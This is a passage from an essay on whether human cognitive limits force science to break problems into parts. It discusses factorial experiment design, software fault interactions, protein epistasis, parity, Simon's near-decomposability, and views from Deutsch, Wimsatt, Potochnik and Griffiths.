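The physicist David Deutsch replied to Rees in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that if human brains lack speed or memory, people can add more of both, as they have long done with pencil and paper and now do with computers. To claim that brains lack something no amount of speed or memory could supply is, in his view, to claim that part of the world has no explanation, which he regards as little different from believing in the supernatural. He thinks the comparison with chimpanzees fails because chimpanzees do not create explanations at all. He holds that any mind that can create explanations, as human minds can, can in principle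 understand anything that can be explained.

Turing's result does not seem to establish that much. A clerk could work through the program of a far more intelligent mind by hand, one symbol at a time, and carry out every step of the reasoning without understanding any of it. Rees makes the related point that even if someone could solve the equations for all the atoms in a forest, the solution would not give scientists the insight they want.

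Deutsch has an answer to both. He regards understanding as a kind of computation, so a person with enough extra speed and memory could do the understanding as well as the clerical work. But someone whose brain had been extended a millionfold would be a poor example of what human reasoning can do. Deutsch also points out that explanations often exist at a higher level, so we can explain why water boils in a kettle without following its molecules. But some complicated things may have no simple higher-level explanation.

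Mathematics has at least one limit that neither collaboration nor machines can remove. Ruelle notes that some short theorems have extremely long proofs, and connects this with Turing's work. Suppose a formula could use the length of a statement to calculate the greatest length its shortest proof could have. A computer could then settle whether any statement was provable by checking every possible text up to that length. It could therefore determine whether any given program would ever stop, which Turing proved no general method can do. So no such formula exists, and some short statements have proofs too long for any person, community or machine to write down. This limit doesn't depend on human concepts, and it applies to learned models too.

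Boudry and colleagues expect any limit on human understanding to be more like a swamp than a wall, with each further step taking more effort but no particular step being impossible. They do not claim that people can understand everything. To show how easily one can be wrong about such limits, they imagine alien scientists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have concluded that creatures adapted to slow speeds and weak gravity would never understand curved space-time. Human brains have barely changed since then, yet physicists now teach students about curved space-time.

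The aliens' mistake is a good warning against premature pessimism, but it does not show that the next pessimist will be wrong. A swamp can stop people as effectively as a wall if each step takes more effort than the last and their resources do not grow. Boudry and colleagues accept that progress may slow and that science might even end one day, but they answer that intuition can improve along with theory. Experts in relativity develop a feeling for it after years of work, and experts in quantum mechanics can often tell that a result is wrong before they can say why. Still, Boudry and colleagues concede that there may eventually be theories that people know to be accurate but nobody can grasp intuitively.

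### Checking every step and grasping the whole

Mathematicians already have a version of this problem. Ruelle describes checking a proof as taking a few small pieces from earlier in the text and confirming that they satisfy certain rules. This requires only a small working memory, however long the proof is. One person reading ten pages a day, an optimistic pace for difficult mathematics, could get through 10,000 pages of the classification of finite simple groups in less than three years. This reader might be sure of every step and still have no idea why there are exactly 26 exceptions.

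Ruelle uses this kind of checking to explain what it means to understand proofs that people write in ordinary mathematical language. But he says that a person who verified a long computer proof step by step would still not understand it as a whole. He reports that the mathematician Pierre Deligne is interested in proofs he can understand, not in computer proofs or proofs too long to understand as a whole. Deligne told him that a proof both ensures that a statement is true and helps people understand it, particularly by relating it to other statements.

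A small working memory hinders the second of these uses much more than the first. Ruelle argues that mathematicians work with named structures such as groups partly because of this limit, since a single word can then stand for a great deal. The limit may also be why they kept working on the classification after accepting it. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a second, more unified version of the proof, expected to run to about 5,000 pages.

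## Does testing N factors take 2^N experiments?

Brodie's figure of 2^N experiments for N yes/no factors is right if the experimenter wants the result for every combination of settings and doesn't rule out any interactions between factors. Experimenters usually want to know less, or are willing to assume something in advance, so they need far fewer runs, where a run is one trial with a chosen setting for every factor.

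### What the extra runs are for

A full factorial design tests every combination and gives as many estimates as it has runs. With ten factors, one of the 1,024 estimates is the overall average, 10 are the effects of single factors, 45 are interactions between pairs, and the other 968 are interactions among three or more factors. Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, wrote that with many factors this wealth of estimates "becomes almost an embarrassment".

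If an experimenter can ignore interactions among three or more factors, the minimum number of runs falls to the number of quantities left to estimate. For 20 factors, these are one average, 20 single-factor effects and 190 two-factor interactions, or 211 in total.

| Factors | All combinations | Average, single effects and pairs | The same plus three-way interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 11 | 15 |
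| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 | 1,351 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 821 | 10,701 |

Box and Hunter gave two reasons for expecting complicated interactions to be small. Most responses change smoothly, so a modest change in temperature or pressure has a fairly steady effect. And people usually compare things that are alike in some way, such as two solvents. Box and Hunter recommended tentatively assuming that these interactions are small and checking the assumption as results came in.

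*The Limits of Phenomenology* (2013) starts from the same exponential growth as Brodie but concludes that scientists need theory to learn something about conditions they have not tested, because testing every condition is hopeless for anything with more than a few. Where no adequate theory exists, they have to make decisions without knowing the risks.

### Three factors in four runs

Leaving out runs carelessly can ruin an experiment. In Rocke's lecture *Fractional Factorial Designs* (2025), a chemist makes two runs at 250 degrees with 1.0% catalyst and two at 200 degrees with 1.5%. If the yield changes, nobody can tell whether the temperature or the catalyst changed it. Statisticians call this confounding. A fractional factorial design also leaves out runs and confounds some effects, but the experimenter chooses which effects are confounded.

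In the baker example from the start, oil, a cool oven and unrested dough each count as −1, and butter, a hot oven and rested dough each count as +1. The scores below come from a worked example by Box and Hunter, applied here to loaves.

| Fat | Oven | Dough | Score | In the four-run design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oil | cool | unrested | 2 | no |
| butter | cool | unrested | 10 | yes |
| oil | hot | unrested | 8 | yes |
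| butter | hot | unrested | 12 | no |
| oil | cool | rested | 6 | yes |
| butter | cool | rested | 8 | no |
| oil | hot | rested | 6 | no |
| butter | hot | rested | 4 | yes |

To choose which four loaves to bake, the baker multiplies the numbers for fat and oven and uses the result to decide whether to rest the dough. Butter in a cool oven gives +1 × −1 = −1, so that dough goes in unrested. Oil in a cool oven gives −1 × −1 = +1, so that dough rests first.

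Across all eight loaves, the butter loaves average 8.5 and the oil loaves 5.5, so butter adds 3 points. In the same way, a hot oven adds 1 and resting takes away 2. With only the four chosen loaves, we would get all three effects wrong. Butter would seem to make no difference, a hot oven to take away 2 points, and resting to take away 4.

In the small experiment, both butter loaves have matching signs for oven and dough (one is hot and rested, the other cool and unrested), while both oil loaves have differing signs. Comparing butter with oil therefore also compares matching signs with differing signs, which is how one measures the interaction between oven and dough. That interaction is large, since a hot oven adds 4 points to unrested loaves but takes 2 from rested ones. Statisticians take half the difference, −3, as its size. The four loaves show only the sum of butter's effect and this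 interaction, 3 + (−3) = 0. Similarly, the oven's effect is mixed with the interaction between fat and dough (1 − 3 = −2), and the effect of resting with the interaction between fat and oven (−2 − 2 = −4).

The baker can't separate these sums using the four scores alone. With good reason to think that no two factors interact, the baker could treat the sums as the single effects. Otherwise the baker can bake the other four loaves, which NIST calls running the "other half" of the design. In those loaves butter seems to add 6 points, because the interaction now counts with the opposite sign: 3 − (−3) = 6. The average of the two estimates, 0 and 6, is 3, the true effect of butter, and half their difference, (0 − 6)/2, is −3, the interaction.

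The four-run design fails so badly here because the interactions are as large as the single effects. Box and Hunter also gave an example with four factors in which the interactions are small. Eight runs gave estimates of 5.4 and 7.6 for the two largest effects, and all 16 runs gave 5.6 and 7.7.

### Fifteen factors in sixteen runs

The savings grow quickly with more factors. A full design for four factors has 16 runs and 11 possible interactions: six between two factors, four among three and one among all four. Multiplying the signs of the factors in an interaction gives a column with a plus or minus for each run, as it did for the baker's dough. An experimenter can use these 11 columns to set 11 more factors. The 16 runs can then test 15 factors, which have 32,768 possible combinations.

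The 16 results are just enough to calculate one average and 15 single effects. Each single effect is mixed up with seven interactions between pairs of factors and many more complicated ones. In exchange, every comparison uses all 16 runs. Eight runs have a given factor at its high setting and eight at its low setting, and every other factor is evenly divided within both groups. Changing one factor at a time would also take 16 runs for 15 factors, but each comparison would use only two runs, so the typical random error would be about 2.8 times as large.

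Box and Hunter showed that running the design again with every sign reversed, for a total of 32 runs, separates the effect of each factor from the interactions between pairs. Those interactions are still mixed up with each other, so an experimenter who cares about particular ones has to add more runs.

When an experimenter has many factors to test and doesn't know which ones matter, it helps to assume instead that only a few do. Box and Hunter described designs for testing 16 factors in 32 runs that work if no more than three of the factors have any effect. Whichever three those are, the 32 runs include each of the eight combinations of their settings four times, so the experimenter can measure every interaction among the three, including the three-way one.

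### How often do interactions matter?

These designs depend on three regularities that statisticians had noticed long before anyone measured how often they hold. Sparsity means that only a few of the possible effects are large enough to matter. Hierarchy means that the effects of single factors tend to matter more than interactions between two factors, which tend to matter more than interactions among three. Heredity means that two factors are more likely to interact if they also have effects on their own.

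Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006), in *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*, checked these regularities against 46 published full factorial experiments, which measured 113 responses in total. Because the experiments covered every combination of factor settings, Li and colleagues could calculate interactions that a smaller design would have to assume were negligible. They counted an effect as active if it stood out clearly from the noise. About 41% of single-factor effects were active, compared with 11% of two-factor interactions and about 7% of three-factor interactions. Heredity was strong, in that two factors interacted about 33% of the time if both had active effects of their own, 4.5% if only one did, and 0.5% if neither did.

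This supports the usual practice of looking for single effects first, but it is weaker support for ignoring interactions altogether. Most of the experiments had only three or four factors. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of factors, so in a larger experiment even a low percentage of them can be a lot. If the same percentages held for 20 factors, there would be about eight active single effects, 21 active two-factor interactions and 80 active three-factor interactions. Nobody knows whether the percentages would hold, and the interactions might be small.

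Li and colleagues also stressed that sparsity partly reflects what the experimenters already knew. People choose which variables to test, how to measure them and how far to change them. A baker tests the oven temperature, not the day of the week, and tries temperatures at which bread is likely to bake. Someone who knew nothing about baking might choose variables that interact in much messier ways. So some of the saving in runs comes from earlier learning rather than from nature, and an experimenter in a new field may have less of that learning to draw on.

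### Settings that trigger software faults

Software is a useful comparison because a program can have hundreds of settings and need not respond smoothly to them. A program might crash only when someone prints a particular font on large paper in landscape format. A tester who tries each setting separately will never see this crash, because it requires all three at once.

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) compared faults in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. For each fault, they counted how many settings had to combine to trigger it. Depending on the system, one setting was enough for 29% to 68% of the faults, and one or two were enough for 70% to 97%. Up to three were enough for 89% to 99%, and no fault required more than six.

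A surprisingly small set of tests can catch every fault that depends on three settings. Ten on/off settings contain 120 groups of three, each with eight combinations, so there are 960 combinations to try. But each test sets all ten, so it tries one combination from every group at once. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), Kuhn, Kacker and Lei show a set of 13 tests that covers all 960, compared with Brodie's figure of 1,024 for ten factors.

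The 13 tests are enough to make a three-setting fault appear, but not to measure the effect of every setting, and somebody still has to recognise that the program has gone wrong and work out why. The fault reports are also biased towards faults that people could find. If a fault needed ten particular on/off settings, a random test would trigger it only once in 1,024 attempts, so it might go unreported for years.

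### Mutations in proteins

Biologists can now run something close to a full factorial design with thousands of combinations. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acids, and a mutation replaces one amino acid in the chain with another. Researchers choose a few positions in the chain, make most or all of the possible variants, and measure how well each one works. They call interactions between mutations epistasis.

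Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, reanalysed 20 datasets of this kind, which varied three to 16 positions and had 32 to 160,000 possible variants. They fitted models to some of the variants and used the models to predict the rest. Models with only single effects explained 91% of the variation in the median dataset. Adding pairwise interactions raised the median to 96%, with a minimum of 92%, and adding three-way interactions made little further difference. In all but one dataset, six to 44 terms were enough to explain 90% of the variation.

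The models also used an S-shaped curve to convert the sum of the effects into the measured result, because measurements often have a floor and a ceiling. For example, if a variant already binds too weakly for the instrument to detect, another harmful mutation cannot lower the reading. Without the curve, single effects explained only 59% of the variation in the median dataset, and single effects and pairs together explained 87%.

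Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, objected to an earlier version of this analysis. They had helped to produce several of the datasets and did not dispute that pairs can explain nearly all the variation in some of them, but they argued that interactions can be common and important without explaining much variation. For one antibody binding to one strain of influenza, the model that predicted best included interactions of up to five mutations. Some of these five-way interactions were about a hundred times as large as the estimated measurement error.

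They gave an example of how the percentages can mislead. Suppose a protein works only if it has two particular mutations. Starting from the original protein, neither mutation does anything alone, so the whole effect is an interaction. But Park and colleagues measure effects as averages over all variants. Half of the variants with the first mutation work and none of those without it do, so on this measure the mutation has a large effect of its own. Single effects then explain two thirds of the variation. If the protein needs three mutations, single effects and pairs together explain 86% of the variation, even though having only one or two of the mutations does nothing.

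*Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (2025) points out that you can't identify an interaction without first defining what no interaction would look like. Average effects are a sensible choice for predicting a variant picked at random, but working out whether evolution could reach a new function one mutation at a time requires knowing what each mutation does to a particular protein.

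The S-shaped curve raises a similar problem. In one antibody dataset, 99.9% of the variants were at the lowest measurable level of binding. Adding the curve increased the share of variation explained by single effects from 1% to 97%. Park and colleagues attribute this increase to the limited range of the measurements. Dupic and colleagues think that the antibody may need several mutations together before it binds at all, in which case the curve hides a real interaction among many mutations. A good fit is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because most variants would fail to bind under either one.

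Other results suggest that the answer varies. *Inference and Visualization of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* looked at a short stretch of RNA that helps bacteria start making a protein. Across three neighbouring positions, a position's effect on its own explained an average of 2.6% of the variation, while three-way interactions involving that position explained an average of 8.4%. *MoCHI*, which introduced software for fitting models with interactions, described the importance of interactions beyond pairs as a major open question.

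Even under the less favourable results, though, an experimenter would need far fewer tests than there are combinations. *How far can you go?* argues that pairs are a good enough approximation for modelling a protein, and estimates that a protein of 300 amino acids would have about 18 million pairwise terms. That is a lot to measure, but it is far less than the number of possible proteins of that length, which has 391 digits.

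### A rule that gives no partial clues

All of these shortcuts fail for some rules. For example, a hall light can have several switches, wired so that flipping any one of them changes whether the light is on. Whether it is on then depends on whether the number of switches in the up position is odd or even. Mathematicians call this rule parity.

Every switch matters, but none of them has an effect on average. Whether the first switch is up or down, the light is on in half of the combinations of the other switches. The same is true of any group of switches that leaves out at least one, so somebody who knows the positions of nine switches out of ten can only guess whether the light is on. In a full factorial analysis, all the single effects and smaller interactions are zero, and the interaction among all N switches accounts for all the variation in the light. Parity is therefore extremely sparse,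 with only one active effect, but it completely violates hierarchy and heredity.

The baker's design would be useless here because it consists of the four runs in which the three signs multiply to +1. The light would be in the same state every time, and the experimenter would conclude that none of the switches did anything. Park and colleagues simulated a protein with a similar property, in which only three-way interactions had any effect. Models with only single effects and pairwise interactions explained none of the variation, while models that also included three-way interactions explained all of it. Neural networks can also have trouble learning parity from examples.

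None of the 20 real protein datasets looked like this, nor did the experiments Li and colleagues collected. Parity occurs in things people build, such as the check digits computers use to detect errors in stored data. It is harder to say how often it occurs in nature, because experimenters who look only for the effects of single factors and pairs would see only noise.

Even a parity rule doesn't always take 2^N tests to learn. Suppose an electrician finds forty switches on a wall and knows that the light follows a parity rule, but not which switches are connected to it. The electrician can put all the switches down, note whether the light is on, and then try each switch alone in the up position. Only the connected switches will change the light, so 41 tests are enough to predict the result of all of the roughly one trillion combinations. Without any such knowledge of the wiring, an electrician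 or a machine would have to try every combination.

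## How does science divide large problems, and when does this fail?

In 1637, René Descartes set out four rules for thinking in his *Discourse on the Method of Rightly Conducting the Reason*. The second was to divide each difficulty into as many parts as possible, and as might be needed to solve it. The third was to start with the simplest things and work up to the more complex, and the fourth was to check that he had left nothing out. An electrician who tests forty switches one at a time is following the second rule.

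Descartes connected this advice with the limits of the mind. In his unfinished *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, he calls memory "perishable and weak" (translated by Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach, 1954). He discusses sequences in which each number is the same multiple of the one before, such as 3, 6, 12, 24, 48. If we know only the 3 and the 12, we can find the 6 between them by taking the square root of their product. Finding the numbers between 3 and 24 is harder, because two are missing and neither is in the middle.

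Finding three missing numbers is easier than finding two, because the problem splits into three easy ones. Someone who knows the 3 and the 48 can find the middle number, 12, as the square root of 3 × 48, and then find the 6 and the 24 in the same way. So how well Descartes's rule works depends on the problem as well as on the person.

### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, who later ran the chess experiments with Chase, asked in *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) why so many things consist of parts within parts. He answered with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each and whose customers keep phoning them. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and if he stops to answer the phone, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds units of ten parts that hold together by themselves. He joins ten of these into a larger unit, and ten larger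 units into a watch, so he loses only the unit he is working on when he answers the phone.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. Hora has to add only ten in a row, and 0.99^10 is about 90%. He has to complete 111 units for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but this adds little work. On average he makes about 1,170 additions per finished watch, while Tempus makes about 2.3 million, roughly 2,000 times as many. Simon estimated 4,000 times because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts. Five is the average loss when a call comes, but most attempts succeed and take ten.

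In Simon's view, evolution works more like Hora than Tempus. Molecules that hold together can become parts of cells, and cells can become parts of animals. Complex things made of stable parts have had time to appear, but most others have not. He warned against taking the story's numbers seriously as estimates for biology, because the story makes unrealistic assumptions about how parts come together.

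He applied the same idea to solving problems. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each has 100^10 combinations, so a burglar would need 50 billion billion tries on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. The parity rule for the hall light gives no such sign that part of an answer is correct.

### Rooms and cubicles

Stable parts are still hard to study separately if they affect one another strongly. Studying them separately is easier when interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts, a property Simon called near-decomposability. Ando and Simon (1961) worked out the mathematics in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, and Simon illustrated the result with the example of a building.

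A small version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each, and loses no heat to the outside. A thin partition separates the cubicles in each room, and a thick wall separates the rooms. Each hour, a cubicle's temperature moves towards that of every other cubicle by a percentage of the difference between the two. The table gives the percentages.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 25 | 0.5 | 0 |
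| A2 | 25 | – | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 0 | – | 25 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.5 | 25 | – |

The large numbers are all inside a room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, this is what happens:

| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| 8 hours | 23.7 | 23.7 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 3 days | 21.9 | 21.9 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 20 days | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

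For the first few hours, the temperatures of the cubicles in each room even out almost independently of the other room. After that, one thermometer per room is enough to predict all later temperatures, because the gap between the rooms shrinks by 1% an hour.

If the wall between the rooms were as thin as the partitions, each 0.5 in the table would be 25. All four cubicles would approach 20 degrees within the same few hours, but their temperatures would differ until they got there, so predicting the temperatures along the way would require keeping track of all four.

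Simon accepted that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all imaginable systems, but he thought they are common in nature. Economies are mostly nearly decomposable, since the price of a product depends mainly on the prices of a few others. Consumers are an exception because they buy from most industries, so their spending links parts of the economy that are otherwise only weakly connected.

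Simon also considered that the world may seem to consist of nearly separate parts only because people miss the rest. If some important systems are complex without having this structure, people may largely fail to notice or understand them, because working out what they do would take too much memory and calculation. The other possibility is that people can understand the world because it does consist of nearly separate parts. Simon did not try to settle the question, though he thought this second explanation was at least half the truth.

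If the first explanation is right, people divide problems successfully because the divisions are real, and a learned model could use them too. The second explanation, which is close to Brodie's, would leave a lot for machines to discover.

### One ball, fifteen balls, a million balls

A problem doesn't always get harder as the number of variables grows. In *Science and Complexity*, Weaver pointed out that physicists can easily predict the path of one ball on a billiard table. Predicting the paths of two or three balls is surprisingly difficult, and ten or fifteen are unmanageable. But with millions of balls on an enormous table, the problem becomes easier again, as long as the questions are about averages. Physicists can calculate how many balls, on average, hit a stretch of the rail each second, or how far a ball rolls before another one hits it.

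Weaver called problems like the single ball "problems of simplicity." Scientists can often solve them by isolating a variable. If someone heats a gas in a sealed, rigid container, the volume and the amount of gas stay the same, so the rise in pressure must come from the temperature.

Problems like the million balls are problems of disorganized complexity, and scientists handle them by averaging. Life insurance companies do the same, since a company cannot tell when a particular customer will die but knows roughly how many will die each year. Averaging works in these cases because the individual movements or deaths are haphazard. Weaver described a case in which it would fail. If somebody lined up the balls parallel to one side of the table and set them all rolling straight towards it, they would never hit each other and would touch only two of the four rails. The usual formulas would be badly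 wrong even though the number of balls had not changed.

Near-decomposability allows a third strategy, separating scales. A chemist studying molecules can treat each atomic nucleus as a single object, although it has moving parts. By Simon's figures, the surface of a nucleus vibrates at least 100 million times as fast as a molecule does. On the molecule's timescale, the nucleus has already settled, like a room that has reached a single temperature.

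Scientists can also idealize, which means assuming something they know to be false. Biologists who study natural selection often assume that a population is infinitely large. In a real population, chance also affects which genes become common. For example, lightning might kill the only three deer with a useful mutation. The larger the population, the less such accidents matter, so in an infinite one only selection is left. Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, points out that the same assumption is useless to a biologist who wants to study the effects of chance.

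Weaver described a large group of problems that lie between the simple and the disorganized ones, and that science had hardly studied. He called them problems of organized complexity. They involve a sizable number of factors that all depend on one another. His examples include what the price of wheat depends on and why an evening primrose opens when it does. Isolating one variable is difficult because the others change with it, and averaging doesn't work because each factor has its own role. In 1948 he wrote that science had to learn to deal with such problems over the next fifty years. He expected help from electronic computers and from teams drawn from different fields, like those in wartime Britain, where an endocrinologist and an X-ray crystallographer had worked on military problems.

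### Finding the part responsible

Biologists faced with organized complexity often try to find out which part does what. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson trace this approach through the history of cell biology, neuroscience and genetics. They distinguish decomposition from localization, which means identifying the component that performs each task.

Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, illustrates localization with research on language. In 1861, Paul Broca attributed the ability to speak to one area near the front of the brain. In 1874, Carl Wernicke divided language into several tasks and assigned them to different areas. Much later, researchers found that electrical stimulation of many areas could disrupt language. Stimulation near the part of the brain that controls movement interfered with the movements of speech, while stimulation further away began to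 affect grammar and meaning. Bechtel thinks that starting with an answer as simple as Broca's is often useful, because new evidence quickly shows what is wrong with it.

Localization can work even when the parts of a system are closely connected. The visual system of macaque monkeys has 32 known areas with roughly 300 connections between them, about a third of those possible, but some areas still deal with colour and others with shape or movement.

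But scientists can easily find separate parts where there are none. Suppose one patient with brain damage can no longer read invented words but still reads familiar ones, while another has the opposite problem. Psychologists have often concluded from such pairs that the brain has two separate routes for reading. Bechtel reports that researchers produced the same pattern by damaging a single simulated neural network, so the pattern does not prove two routes exist. He also suggests that the network could behave this way only because its parts did different work, which would support a milder form of localization.

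### Half of the problem of heredity

From Aristotle until about 1900, scientists who studied heredity expected a single explanation for both how traits pass from parents to offspring and how those traits form as the offspring grow. *Reductionism and its heuristics* (Wimsatt, 2006) describes how geneticists separated these two questions.

In 1909, the biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan complained that the new science of genetics did not explain how traits form. Two years later, he traced a mutation that gives fruit flies white eyes to a particular chromosome. His group went on to use the behavior of chromosomes to explain, in great detail, how traits are inherited. Their critics kept asking how organisms grow. In 1922, Hermann Muller pointed out that mutations with completely different effects on the body all passed to offspring equally well. So how a gene is inherited does not depend on what it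 does in the body.

Muller's point justified studying inheritance separately. This produced excellent results, but they did not explain how an egg turns into a fly. Biologists who later combined genetics with the theory of evolution largely left growth out. According to Wimsatt, only the rise of evolutionary developmental biology, in the two decades before he wrote, reunited the studies of inheritance and growth. He concludes more generally that simplifying a problem replaces it with a related one, and people can easily mistake the answer to the new problem for an answer to the old one.

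### Traits with thousands of causes

Gregor Mendel, who founded genetics with his experiments on peas, chose seven of 22 traits because they stayed much the same in different conditions. Wimsatt thinks Mendel probably also excluded traits that depend on interactions between genes, without intending to. Mendel's simple laws fitted the remaining traits well.

Localization, or finding the part responsible for a result, fails for human height because no part is responsible for more than a tiny share of the variation. Thousands of genetic differences between people affect height, most of them only slightly, and so does nutrition. If 10,000 independent differences had equal effects and nothing else mattered, each would account for 0.01% of the variation. A researcher could locate one of them exactly, learn everything it does, and still have almost no idea why one person is taller than another.

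Adding up all the small effects can still give a useful prediction if interactions between them don't matter much. But the sum does not explain how bones grow, and the prediction may not hold for people who eat very differently from those the researchers studied.

Genes also tend to have more than one effect. Morgan wrote in 1916 that a gene may visibly affect several parts of the body, and that calling a trait the product of a gene means only that the trait is the gene's "most conspicuous effect". An experimenter who disables a gene and sees one thing go wrong may conclude that the gene's function is to prevent it. Wimsatt notes that the same reasoning would make spark plugs "sputter suppressors", because an engine sputters without them.

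### Parts that behave differently alone

Taking a system apart can also change how its parts behave. Many bacteria make the amino acid isoleucine from another amino acid, threonine, in five steps. Each step needs an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. The first enzyme works quickly in a test tube with plenty of threonine, but in the cell, isoleucine from the end of the chain attaches to it and slows it down, so the bacterium stops making isoleucine when it has enough. A biochemist who tested each enzyme alone, with only its starting material, would measure all five speeds correctly but wrongly predict from them that a cell full of isoleucine keeps making more.

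Wimsatt lists as a common error studying parts under different, often inconsistent conditions and assuming that the results will still hold when the parts are put back together. Ecologists can make this mistake when they study species one at a time and combine the results to predict what a whole community will do. The parts interact, like the baker's oven and dough, but nobody has varied them together.

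The isoleucine case is easy to fix, because the biochemist can add isoleucine to the test tube and measure how much the enzyme slows down. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on how biochemists study such chains of reactions, defends working with isolated parts against two challenges from Bechtel and Richardson. The first is that the chains lack the separable structure this method assumes, and the second is that whole chains behave in ways that their isolated parts cannot explain. The thesis rejects both, and argues against the first that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of separability to look for.

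But the biochemist needs to know which substances to add to the enzyme. A cell contains thousands of them, and any one might affect the enzyme, perhaps only in combination with others. Testing every combination would require exponentially many experiments, which taking the cell apart was supposed to avoid.

### What simplifying leaves out

Wimsatt accepts taking systems apart as a way to study them. People have limited memory and time, and any real system is too complicated to study in full, so scientists have to use heuristics, which are rules of thumb that save effort but sometimes give wrong answers. His main point is that these errors follow a pattern.

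A biologist who wants to explain an animal in terms of its organs has to simplify both the animal and its surroundings. Treating the animal as uniform and unchanging would leave no organs to study, so the biologist simplifies the surroundings first, and more drastically. In Wimsatt's view, this happens whenever researchers explain something by its parts, and they tend to miss the influence of everything outside it.

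Thick fur helps an animal in the Arctic and harms it in a desert, so an animal's fitness depends partly on its surroundings. Yet biologists sometimes describe fitness as if it belonged to an animal or a gene by itself. An experimenter who never changes the surroundings may think they make no difference.

Wimsatt suggests drawing the boundary of the system in several places and comparing the results. Researchers who try to explain something by its parts often have to include more of what surrounds it. Those who studied how genes copy themselves, for instance, found that they had to consider the whole cell. He also points out that very few properties of a thing are just the sum of its parts' properties. The pieces of a watch have the same total weight however they are arranged, but they tell the time only when they are assembled correctly.

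Potochnik also starts from the limits of human minds, but is much less inclined to see false assumptions as a source of error. Many causes act at once, and people need simple patterns to understand and control the world. If someone leaves a can of hairspray in a car on a hot day, the pressure in the can rises with the temperature, roughly as the ideal gas law predicts. That law treats molecules as points that do not affect each other, which is false. The car heats up because sunlight gets in through the windows more easily than heat gets out. Both patterns are real, and which one explains what happened to the can depends on what the person asking wants to know. For Potochnik, a false assumption that brings out the right pattern is part of understanding the event, and scientists need not plan to replace it later.

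Even a mind without human limits would need to simplify some problems, because some patterns exist only in averages. A machine that tracked every molecule of air in a building would still have to average the molecules' energies in each room to find out which room was warmer.

Potochnik accepts that this way of working gives up some truth, as well as the hope that all of science will fit together. One biologist may assume that a population of deer is infinite in order to study selection, while another assumes it is small in order to study chance. Both can be right to do so, but their assumptions contradict each other. Science therefore produces "piecemeal, interest-guided glimpses" of patterns. This loss is harder to repair than the one that worries Wimsatt. A biologist who has left out an animal's surroundings can put them back in, but nobody can simply add a model of an infinite herd to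 a model of the same herd with fifty members.

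## Do people divide problems because their capacity is limited?

Brodie and King both say that people divide large problems because human minds are too small to handle them whole, but the habit could have other causes. A couple planning their wedding, for example, might choose the food, then the music, then the seating.

The couple may do this because they can't think about the band, cake and seating plan all at once. But the choice of band has little effect on which cake is best, so the problem may already consist of nearly separate parts. The couple also lack data, because they have never organised a wedding and can't try out every combination, so they have to assume that they can judge each choice by itself. And they have to instruct a caterer, who needs to know about the food but not the music.

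All four explanations could be true of the same wedding, but they make different predictions about a reasoner with far more memory and computing power than a person.

| Why people divide problems | What a reasoner with much greater capacity would do |
|---|---|
| Small working memory | Divide less, or into larger parts |
| The problem comes in parts | Divide in the same places |
| Scarce data | Simplify just as much until it had more data |
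| Communication | Divide just as much if it had to explain its work to others |

Only small working memory predicts that greater capacity would be enough by itself to reduce the need for division.

### Three human limits

Griffiths (2020) combines three of these explanations in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*. He argues that people's limited time, computation and communication produce much of what seems distinctive about human intelligence.

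People have limited time, which limits how much data they can learn from. Nobody gets a million hours of experience, so people need built-in expectations that let them learn from a few examples. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from more than 400 billion words and pieces of words, which would take a person more than 5,000 years to say at 150 a minute.

People also can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they need language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals. Machines can copy what they have learned directly to other machines, so Griffiths thinks they could do without these things.

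Griffiths argues that people set subgoals, or intermediate goals on the way to a final one, because their computation is limited. With enough computation, he says, a reasoner could plan all the way to the end. Go experts have found some of AI systems' moves alien because they could not see what the moves were for. Griffiths explains that such a move may have no purpose except a small expected advantage many turns later.

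But the computing power needed to plan without subgoals can be enormous. Suppose a traveller has three choices at every step and the destination is ten steps away. There are 3^10, or 59,049, routes to consider. If the traveller knows a place halfway, there are 243 routes to it and 243 onwards, or 486 in total. Without the halfway place, a planner a thousand times as fast could look only about six steps further in the same time. So subgoals would help any reasoner with finite computing power if the problem was large enough.

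Griffiths's other example is the Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, using methods that have subgoals and fit in a short booklet. Griffiths contrasts these methods with a gigantic lookup table of shortest solutions. Tomas Rokicki and colleagues used computers to prove that 20 moves are always enough. Yet they first divided the cube's arrangements into about two billion sets, which the computers could deal with separately.

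### Choosing a stop on the way

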